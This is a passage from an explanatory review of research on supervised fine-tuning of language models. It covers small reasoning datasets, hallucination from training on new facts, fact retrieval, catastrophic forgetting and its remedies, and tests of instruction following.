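| LIMO | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| LIMO | The LIMO set | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | Random sample of the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| s1 | The chosen questions | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
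| s1 | The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek | Output of R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The s1 model trained on the whole pool solved one more problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −13 to +20 points. The two groups' scores for the same starting model also differ by ten points. The improvement from about 20% to over 50% is too large to explain as noise, but the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

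Part of the gain comes from writing more before answering. When the s1 model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues could suppress it and add the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% with no further training. Training worked even though, by the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions in the training set reached the correct answer.

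Both groups credit pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of reasoning in its trillions of pretraining tokens, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Ye and colleagues tested a version of this claim by fine-tuning an older model of the same size and architecture, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included better math and code, which probably explains much of the difference, although the models' post-training also differed.

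Neither experiment started from a base model, so a thousand examples did not teach competition mathematics to a model trained only to predict web text. The examples were also expensive to produce. Developers first had to build strong reasoning models whose solutions could be copied, and LIMO's filtering alone required running such models many times over a vast pool of problems.

### Format or ability?

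In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, on only ten examples. They then damaged the examples in various ways to see which features mattered. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Step-by-step solutions with correct answers | 64.0 |
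| Step-by-step solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps disrupted | 52.4 |
| Solutions containing garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Correct answers without any steps | 8.3 |

Wrong answers in the training examples barely lower the score, so the model can't have learned much mathematics from them. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from imitating a format. This format also helps the model calculate, because each written step gives it an intermediate result to use in the next one. A model that has learned to give only the final answer must do the whole calculation without writing anything down. That would explain why training on ten correct answers without steps lowered the score to 8.3.

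More data added little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its average score rose from 62.4 to 65.3 as the number of examples from each source went from 2 to 10, then stayed below 65.3 up to 2,500. Raghavendra and colleagues saw steady improvement over a similar range, but they used general base models that started out much worse at mathematics. Ten examples brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to its official tuned version (57.3 against 61.0 on a slightly wider set of tests), so it had less left to gain.

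Ten examples did much less for other base models. Llama 3.1 8B went from 3.6 to 11.2, compared with 38.9 for its official tuned version, and DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9 to 10.2, compared with 37.8. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models cannot learn the format from so few examples. However, DeepSeek-Math-7B had exactly the same score before and after on four of the six benchmarks, which suggests that fine-tuning barely changed its behaviour. The learning rate may have been too low, or the training too short, for a fair test.

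### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning can build mathematical skill on methods that a base model has already seen thousands of times, but it has no such basis for teaching an unfamiliar fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of including facts the model lacks in fine-tuning data in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and organisations.

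To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times, using ten different prompts with worked examples. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of facts from different categories and tested it on other questions. They report results both from stopping training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and from continuing for 50 epochs.

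| Model's answers to the training questions beforehand | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only when sampling at random | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed dataset but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference to its test score. Once training continued long enough for the model to learn them, they did real damage. Across all the mixtures, a simple linear formula predicted test accuracy well:

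$$\text{Accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

*N*<sub>known</sub> and *N*<sub>unknown</sub> are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer, and |*D*| is the size of the dataset. A model should score about 44% after learning a dataset of only known facts, and about 29% after learning one of only unknown facts.

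Some of the lost points were on facts the model had known securely. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that its base version had always got right. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related explanation from other researchers, who found that newly learned answers become more likely even in contexts where they are irrelevant. Ren and Sutherland measured a similar effect.

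Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" avoided most of the problem. When half the training questions were unknown, a model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered slightly fewer, with the same accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues think their results support the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining. They also think fine-tuning teaches more than style, because the model recalled other facts better after training on facts it sometimes got right than after training on facts it always got right. They tested only one model, on answers a few words long, so the size of these effects in ordinary instruction tuning is unclear.

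### Long answers and borrowed phrases

Instruction datasets usually contain long answers, and a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and other base models on five datasets, including LIMA, and compared LoRA with training all the weights.

GPT-4 rated answers from LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples as more factual and helpful than those from full fine-tuning on 326,000. Using the larger dataset with LoRA hardly helped. LoRA mostly changed the model's predictions at the start of each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed them throughout. Human experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the fully fine-tuned models' answers, and about 72% of those phrases appeared in the training data. When asked for the longest word in English, one model replied "Hooptown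 U.S.A.", apparently from a training example about a basketball tournament in Spokane, Washington.

Imitating long answers caused errors too. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses and trained a second model on the result. In about half of the comparisons, experts found that only the model trained on the original responses had invented something. In 32.5% it had invented facts while extending its answer, and in 18% its main claim was false. LIMA's detailed style suits a model with enough knowledge to support it, which Llama 2 7B often lacked.

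The comparison with full fine-tuning is less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, five times the rate Raghavendra and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, so some of the damage may come from large updates rather than the data. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B also outperformed all the models Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned, which they attribute to reinforcement learning or to better and larger training data.

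### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

If fine-tuning adds facts slowly and with some drawbacks, it may improve factual answers mainly by making facts the model already knows accessible. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated learning facts from learning to retrieve them in a small model, Pythia-410M, using invented countries and capitals.

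The researchers first trained two copies of the model on the same 1,000 facts. One copy's training data contained only statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other's also presented the facts in four more forms, including a question with its answer and a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The researchers then trained both copies on 1,000 new facts, written only as statements. Finally, they prompted both copies for the new capitals in several ways.

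| Prompt for a new fact | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The copies had identical training on the new facts and scored equally well on them when prompted with a statement, so the large differences in the second and third rows must come from what the copies had learned before that training. The first copy still scored zero on the list-style prompt after training on the new facts for four times as long.

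The earlier examples did not need to be true. After training on wrong capitals in a different form, the model retrieved the new, correct capitals 68.1% of the time, averaged over the second and third prompts. Examples about currencies raised the average to 94.4%. A few question-answer pairs can therefore help a model retrieve facts that the pairs don't contain, which may partly explain how LIMA's thousand examples made so much of a base model's knowledge usable.

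Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal state just before the answer. When they replaced the state produced by the list-style prompt with the one produced by a statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%, which shows that the fact was already in the weights. The effect was small for the possessive prompt in the last row, and it is probably weaker in large models, whose pretraining text already presents facts in many forms. Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer the list-style prompt 60.3% of the time without any special preparation.

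Raghavendra and colleagues found something similar with real facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its training data ended, then asked questions that required combining each event with another fact. The base model got 37% right. A version first trained to answer such questions step by step, using only older facts, got 55%. Putting the event in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on it, and raised the second version's score to 71%.

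### Why developers use more data, then reinforcement learning

Developers of recent open models fine-tune on far more than a thousand examples. The Tülu 3 fine-tuning set has about 940,000, and the Olmo 3 set for reasoning models has over two million. SmolLM3's set has about 1.8 billion tokens, 2,400 times the size of LIMA.

Much of the extra data extends the range of tasks a model does well. A general assistant has to write programs, use tools, obey exact constraints and keep track of long conversations. In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, a general dataset like LIMA did little for a particular skill such as mathematics. More examples of the same skill also help, with diminishing returns. By their fitted curve, doubling Llama 3 8B's mathematics score takes about 200 times as much data. Doubling its programming score would take 11 million times as much, so it makes sense to look for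 another method.

Reinforcement learning is that method, and it also addresses two weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the dataset contains, including the wrong answers in nearly half of s1's examples, while a reward can depend on whether the answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to state facts whether or not it has learned them. Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, developers can reward it for answering "I don't know" to the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

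*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the Korean company LG trained its EXAONE 4.0 models in several stages. The developers first trained the models to answer both with and without written-out reasoning. Later stages trained them to prefer responses that were correct, brief and consistent in language. Post-training also included reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first because reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 32 attempts then has about a 3% chance of containing a correct one, so most batches contain nothing to reinforce. If a modest set of demonstrations raises the success rate to 20%, nearly every batch contains a correct attempt.

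## What does a model lose when its training data narrows from web text to curated answers?

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made people like the model's answers more, but it also made the model do worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), picking sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop in performance an "alignment tax".

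To reduce the drop in performance, they combined the reinforcement learning updates with updates that raised the probability of pretraining text. The drop shrank on every test, and people liked the answers as much as before. Scores even rose above GPT-3's on HellaSwag, but remained lower than GPT-3's on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

They also tried strengthening a KL penalty that kept the model's answers close to those it gave before reinforcement learning. This greatly reduced reward and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD, probably because the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining updates covered varied text. All these results come from the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show what a model loses from supervised fine-tuning alone.

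### Why nothing holds other behaviour in place

Fine-tuning computes the loss only on the new examples. If a model's French gets worse during pretraining, its loss on French text rises and gradient updates correct the decline. If the curated set is entirely in English, the loss no longer measures the model's French, so it can get worse without being corrected.

English and French requests share weights and features, so training the model to start answers with an English word partly carries over to French requests. Nothing in fine-tuning counteracts this, as French pages would in pretraining.

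*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the missing correction matters. The researchers trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. They then repeated the experiment with one change, which was to have the model write examples of the earlier tasks before each new task and mix these into the training data. This time the model forgot nothing, which shows that it had enough room for all four tasks.

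Their objective adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

*L*<sub>replay</sub> measures either how badly the model predicts the old text or how much its predictions on that text have changed. Ordinary fine-tuning sets λ to zero.

A model can also run out of capacity to learn new material without forgetting old material. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, mostly in English, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English, even with replay. A similar model pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. LIMA's base model was pretrained on about 22 tokens per weight, so limited capacity should not have forced it to forget much. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model was trained on over 800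 tokens per weight.

### The first tuning of a base model

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses some facts but gets better at using others may score the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They measured *F*, the share of questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it.

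Most of their tests were multiple-choice, so some of these changes come from lucky guesses. A model that guesses among *k* options is wrong *k* − 1 times for every time it is right. If its accuracy is *a*, lucky guesses should therefore account for about (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of its answers. Harmon and colleagues subtract the changes that guessing would produce:

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(F-\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\;0\right)$$

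Suppose a model's accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 75% because its answers change from right to wrong on 15% of the questions and from wrong to right on 10%. Guessing explains 1.7 points of the loss, which leaves 13.3%, but average accuracy drops by only 5 points.

They applied this to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks divided into almost 100 subjects. Forgetting was low to moderate when developers had instruction-tuned a Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 base model. It was highest for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. Many answers to mathematics questions changed from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues attribute such gains largely to better use of knowledge the base model already contained.

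The same caution applies to the losses, since a model that answers wrongly may have stopped producing a fact it still stores. Harmon and colleagues also sampled the answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so even an unchanged model would have answered some questions differently between runs. Their correction accounts for blind guessing but not for random switching between two plausible options.

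Models fine-tuned on the small s1 and LIMO datasets, which have about 1,000 reasoning examples each, forgot very little, though they had started from instruction-tuned models. Among models trained on larger reasoning datasets, those trained on a broad mixture forgot a small to moderate amount, while those trained only on programming forgot a lot. Some of the programming models' errors were failures to follow the test's format, such as answering with a number when the test required a letter.

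### Further tuning of a model that already follows instructions

Many companies fine-tune a finished assistant again for their own field. The assistant has more behaviour to lose than a base model, including instruction following. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied such losses in *CapTrack*, using seven instruction-tuned models of up to 80 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 60,000 examples, half general and half legal or medical, and retested it on 28 benchmarks.

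The table gives changes relative to the original model's score after fine-tuning on the legal mixture, averaged over each family's models.

| What changed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length and detail of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

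Performance in other languages dropped by up to 29.4%, again in the Llama models. The drop is relative, so a score of 60 would fall to about 42. Knowledge tests can fail to show any of this damage. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a hard version of MMLU but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

Not every change is a loss to the user. Some people would welcome shorter answers with fewer bullet points. Gemma models completed 54.9% fewer tasks with missing information, mostly because they refused more often. Refusing may be the right response when the missing information is essential. The drops in coverage and instruction following are more clearly losses.

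*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses after narrower training. It compared 19 specialised models with the models they came from, which already followed instructions well.

| Speciality | Models | Change in the trained skill | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | AIME 2024: 11.3% to 56.0% | Following formatting instructions: 71.3% to 52.7% |
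| Programming | 8 | LiveCodeBench: 20.1% to 55.5% | Answering questions in a conversation: 95.9% to 62.2% |
| Nutrition | 3 | Average error: 35.3 to 16.4 | Replying in the user's language: 77.3% to 1.9% |

The nutrition models had learned from English descriptions of meals. When given the message "Hello, world!", one estimated the message's carbohydrate content. Similarly, the models Hewitt and colleagues trained on chess answered almost every request with a chess game.

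The 11 measures of general ability fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Two nutrition measures, which fell by about 75 points each, account for much of this. The other nine fell by 23.7 points on average, still far more than Harmon and colleagues' results suggest for the first tuning of a base model. Training on a varied instruction set at least rewards a model for handling many kinds of request, whereas training on 60,000 mathematics solutions rewards it only for solving mathematics problems.

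### Randomness, calibration and reliance on the prompt

Instruction tuning is meant to remove some randomness. In the invented corpus, where answers followed only 2% of bare requests, the choice between the three kinds of continuation has an entropy of 0.75 nats. If tuning raises the share of answers to 95% and shrinks the other two shares in proportion, the entropy falls to 0.23 nats.

Tuning also removes variety wherever the curated answers agree. Suppose ten examples ask for a dog's name, and the answers give ten different names but all begin with "Here's a great name". A model that learns the pattern will keep varying the name but begin every answer with that phrase. LIMA found that a consistent style makes a small dataset easier to learn from, but it also teaches the model to repeat that style. In CapTrack, fine-tuned models' answers became shorter and more uniform in length.

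InstructGPT showed a similar loss of randomness in a test of social bias, which compares the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences. When Ouyang and colleagues told the model to be respectful, it split its probability less evenly between the sentences than it did without that instruction. They thought instructed models were simply more certain of their outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped.

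Greater certainty can harm calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. Pretraining rewards calibration, but fine-tuning usually shows the model only one answer per prompt, several times. Suppose a prompt has ten equally good answers. A model that gives each a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 nats, whichever one a new writer chooses. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 has an average loss of 4.2 nats across the ten answers.

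This may be part of why InstructGPT's supervised model and LIMA got worse at predicting held-out answers as training went on. But held-out loss measures only how well a model predicts wording, so a model could have a high loss and still estimate accurately how likely its factual claims are to be true.

Tuning also changes how much a model relies on its prompt. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 by putting false statements, such as the claim that London is the capital of France, before factual questions. The test used only facts that each model got right without the false statement. The base versions mostly followed the false statements as often as the tuned ones, or more often, but Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its tuned version followed them 18.1% more than its base version.

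Resisting a false claim is useful, but a model that does this could also ignore a correct update to an outdated fact. Tuning doesn't make models ignore supplied text in general. On tasks like summarising, where the answer should use only information from the input, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both comparisons involve more than supervised fine-tuning, so a later stage of training could explain either result.

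### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They trained many copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different settings, and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Copies trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities. Copies trained with supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their old abilities.

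To run hundreds of complete experiments, the researchers moved to a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits by whether they were odd or even. Any odd digit was a correct label for an odd one, and any even digit for an even one. They then fine-tuned the classifier on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

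Supervised fine-tuning in this experiment trained the model on one arbitrary set of correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label. Across both methods, the KL divergence between the original and new models on the digit task closely predicted forgetting, with an *R*² of 0.96 for a quadratic curve. The distance the weights had moved was a much weaker predictor, with *R*² values from 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence gave an *R*² of 0.71.

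Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning does, because it only strengthens answers the model already gives. Suppose a base model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.30, another correct answer 0.01, and wrong answers the remaining 0.69. Rewarding both correct answers equally raises their probabilities by the same factor, to about 0.97 and 0.03. A curated dataset might contain only the second answer, and fine-tuning on it then pushes that answer's probability towards 1 and the first answer's towards 0.

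KL(new ‖ base), which averages over the new model's answers, measures how far each change moves the model from the base. Training only on the second answer gives a KL of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. Keeping both answers in their original proportion gives log(1/0.31), or 1.2 nats, the lowest possible value for a model that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at this closest solution.

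Their forgetting measurements use the opposite order, KL(base ‖ new), which would be infinite here because the new model assigns no probability to wrong answers that the base model often produced. If the new model instead assigns 1% to the wrong answers, and the model trained only on the second answer assigns 1% to the first, the divergences are 3.9 nats and 2.6 nats respectively, so the ranking stays the same.

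If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from the original, supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen answers should cause no more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the classifier on labels drawn from the correct distribution closest to the original model. This classifier forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

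### Does the KL rule hold elsewhere?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained small instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B's scores on other tasks fell by 36.4 points on average, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, both stayed about the same as before training.

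KL divergence predicted forgetting less well here. Its correlation with the average drop on other tasks was 0.52 across 18 trained models. Squaring this gives 0.27 for a straight-line fit, which isn't directly comparable with Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.96 or 0.71 for curves.

The weakness comes partly from combining three tasks with very different scales. The supervised models' KL divergences were around 800 to 1,250 on Countdown but only 3 to 61 on the other two tasks. When calculated for each task from the published figures, the correlations between divergence and forgetting are about 0.75 for instruction following, 0.90 for exam questions and 0.90 for Countdown. Each correlation uses only six models, and much of the pattern comes from the reinforcement learning models, which had low divergence and forgot little. Among the supervised models, a larger divergence did not always mean more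 forgetting.

The theory does not explain one of Chen and colleagues' results. They had each model answer the training prompts, then fine-tuned it on only its correct answers. These answers are samples from the correct distribution closest to the original model, the same kind of data that worked so well for the image classifier. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on exam questions, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL divergence from the original model ended at 39, compared with 4 after reinforcement learning. With at most five answers per prompt, two passes over the data and a high learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the model may have grown too confident in the particular answers it saw.

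Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the supervised model, but kept more of its old abilities. It also kept 72.5% of the attention heads they identified as important to the original model's answers, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model. However, they tested only one model, and they measured KL divergence on tests of the old abilities instead of on the new task.

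These papers use KL divergence in different ways:

| Work | Order | Text used |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, predicting forgetting | KL(base ‖ new) | New task |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, the proof | KL(new ‖ base) | New task |
| Chen and colleagues, correlation of 0.52 | KL(base ‖ new) | 100 held-out examples |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | KL(base ‖ new) | Tests of old abilities |
| Marek and colleagues, penalty during training | KL(base ‖ new) | Replayed text |

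All the language models in the first four rows had already been instruction-tuned, so the rule may not apply to the first tuning of a base model. Raising the share of answers from 2% to 95% in the invented corpus requires a KL(new ‖ base) of at least 3.5 nats, however gently a developer trains the model. That change is the purpose of the training, and Harmon and colleagues' results suggest it needn't cause much forgetting.

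### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on old abilities | Effect on the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying pretraining text, with a KL penalty | Almost no forgetting | Still learned, if the model has room |
| Replaying text the model wrote itself, with a KL penalty | Almost no forgetting | Still learned, if the model has room |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, generated once | Severe forgetting | Usually learned |
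| The same, with new answers for every epoch | Little or no forgetting | As good as ordinary fine-tuning, or better |
| Reinforcement learning | Little forgetting | Better on some tasks, worse on others |
| Lower learning rate | Less forgetting | Slower, and sometimes never as good |
| LoRA | Mixed results | Usually learned less well |
| Averaging the old and new weights | Mixed results | Partly lost |

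Replay gives the strongest results. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tracked its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama 3's pretraining data, so they replayed two substitutes. One was Olmo 3's public data. The other was text the model wrote when given only the token that marks the start of a text. Although the model was instruction-tuned, this text included medical abstracts, an essay on Cinderella and Python code.

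Replaying either substitute with a KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting. Training on the Olmo 3 text with the ordinary next-token loss made forgetting worse than no replay, probably because the text was new to the model in some ways and shifted it towards another distribution. The KL term only penalizes changes to the model's old predictions, so the replayed text doesn't have to match the original corpus exactly.

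Replay also allows faster training. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, halving a low learning rate roughly doubled the steps needed to reach the same loss but reduced forgetting only a little more. Replay kept forgetting low even at a high learning rate.

Results on LoRA conflict. Thede and colleagues found that lower-rank adapters forgot less and learned less. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited LoRA. Results on weight averaging are also mixed. In CapTrack, averaging preserved more of the old skill but lost some of the new, while Harmon and colleagues found that mixing in even a little of the original model could make the new one worse.

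General instruction data doesn't reliably help either. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with an equally large sample of Tülu 3, some abilities suffered less and others more. Direct preference optimisation, a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, recovered more. It reduced the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%, and their coverage of relevant points ended 4.8% above its original level.

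When a model has already been fine-tuned, Tang and colleagues propose using the original model alongside it. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original takes that answer as input and produces the final one. The pair scored 53.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.0% for the fine-tuned models alone, and replied in the user's language 73.7% of the time on the nutrition task, up from 1.9%. The original model keeps its abilities because its weights never change, but every request needs two models.

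## Does the learned behaviour hold on inputs unlike the training examples?

The nutrition models that stopped replying in the user's language had trained only on English descriptions of meals. Two rules fit such data equally well: answer in English, or answer in the language of the request. Any small dataset leaves many choices of this kind open. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two rules, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, after seeing a dataset *D*:

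$$\frac{P(r_1\mid D)}{P(r_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid r_1)}{P(D\mid r_2)}$$

If both rules predict the dataset equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same as before training, even if we add another thousand English examples. But suppose we add one French request with a French answer, and the first rule gives that answer a probability of 0.01 while the second gives it 0.9. The odds then shift toward the second rule by a factor of 90. This may be why adding 30 dialogues improved LIMA's conversations so much.

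Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation. Before fine-tuning, the nutrition models usually replied in the user's language, so the prior odds favoured the second rule, yet training on English answers made English more likely everywhere. The base model's prior strongly influences which rule it learns but doesn't fully determine it.

### Training with the task removed

Early instruction tuning used large collections of language tasks, and many researchers took good results on new tasks as evidence that models had learned to follow instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this interpretation by corrupting the instructions. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on up to 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two worked examples and the input.

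One experiment removed the task definitions. Classification tasks kept only the list of possible labels, and most other tasks kept nothing. The resulting models scored almost as well as models trained and tested with full definitions. A second experiment kept the definitions but used worked examples whose answers were correctly formatted but wrong. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training inputs per task, though correct examples were slightly better with 200.

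Much of the gain came from learning which answers were allowed. Training on a single input per task raised the share of answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as picking a valid label at random (42.6%). With 200 inputs per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model did learn more than the set of valid labels, but far less than a comparison with the untuned model suggests.

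Kung and Peng repeated the first experiment on larger models. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Model | Definition | Classification, correct | Writing tasks, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, untuned | Full | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned on the tasks | Full | 59.2% | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, tuned on the tasks | Stripped | 56.6% | 45.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | Full | 45.1% | 44.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | Stripped | 41.7% | 34.8 |

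Alpaca, which was trained on varied instructions rather than these tasks, scored nearly ten points lower on writing tasks when the definition was removed, so it evidently used the definition.

The experiments are weaker evidence against instruction following than they look, because each removed one source of information about the task and left another in place. A model without a definition still had worked examples, and a model trained on wrong examples still had the definition. Kung and Peng also acknowledge that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree. Response tuning later supported that possibility, since models trained without any instructions still followed instructions at test time.

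### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

A better test uses requests for which the usual answer is wrong. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (July 2026), Farajidizaji and Raina gave models the same inputs with two different instructions. The standard instruction was to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question, identify the sentiment of a text or solve an arithmetic problem. The conflicting instruction was to choose an incorrect option, give the opposite sentiment or give twice the answer.

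Their failure rate counts only questions that a model can answer. With *y* for the correct answer, it is

$$\text{Failure rate}=P\big(\hat y_{\text{conflicting}}=y\mid\hat y_{\text{standard}}=y\big)$$

The study tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on nine datasets, with three wordings of each instruction. The table gives average failure rates on five of the datasets.

| Weights | Reading comprehension | Science questions | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
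|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

The 2-billion-parameter model answered 81.1% of the reading questions correctly when asked for the correct option, and still chose the correct option 80.6% of the time when asked for a wrong one. Nearly every multiple-choice question in its training data presumably came with a request for the right answer, so choosing the right option and following the request would rarely have led to different answers. The largest model mostly behaves as if it had learned to follow the request.

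Some of these figures are unreliable. The smallest model solved only about 16 of the 180 MultiArith problems, so its failure rate there is based on very few problems. For the 9-billion-weight model on financial news, the rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so a slight rephrasing could change whether the model mostly complied.

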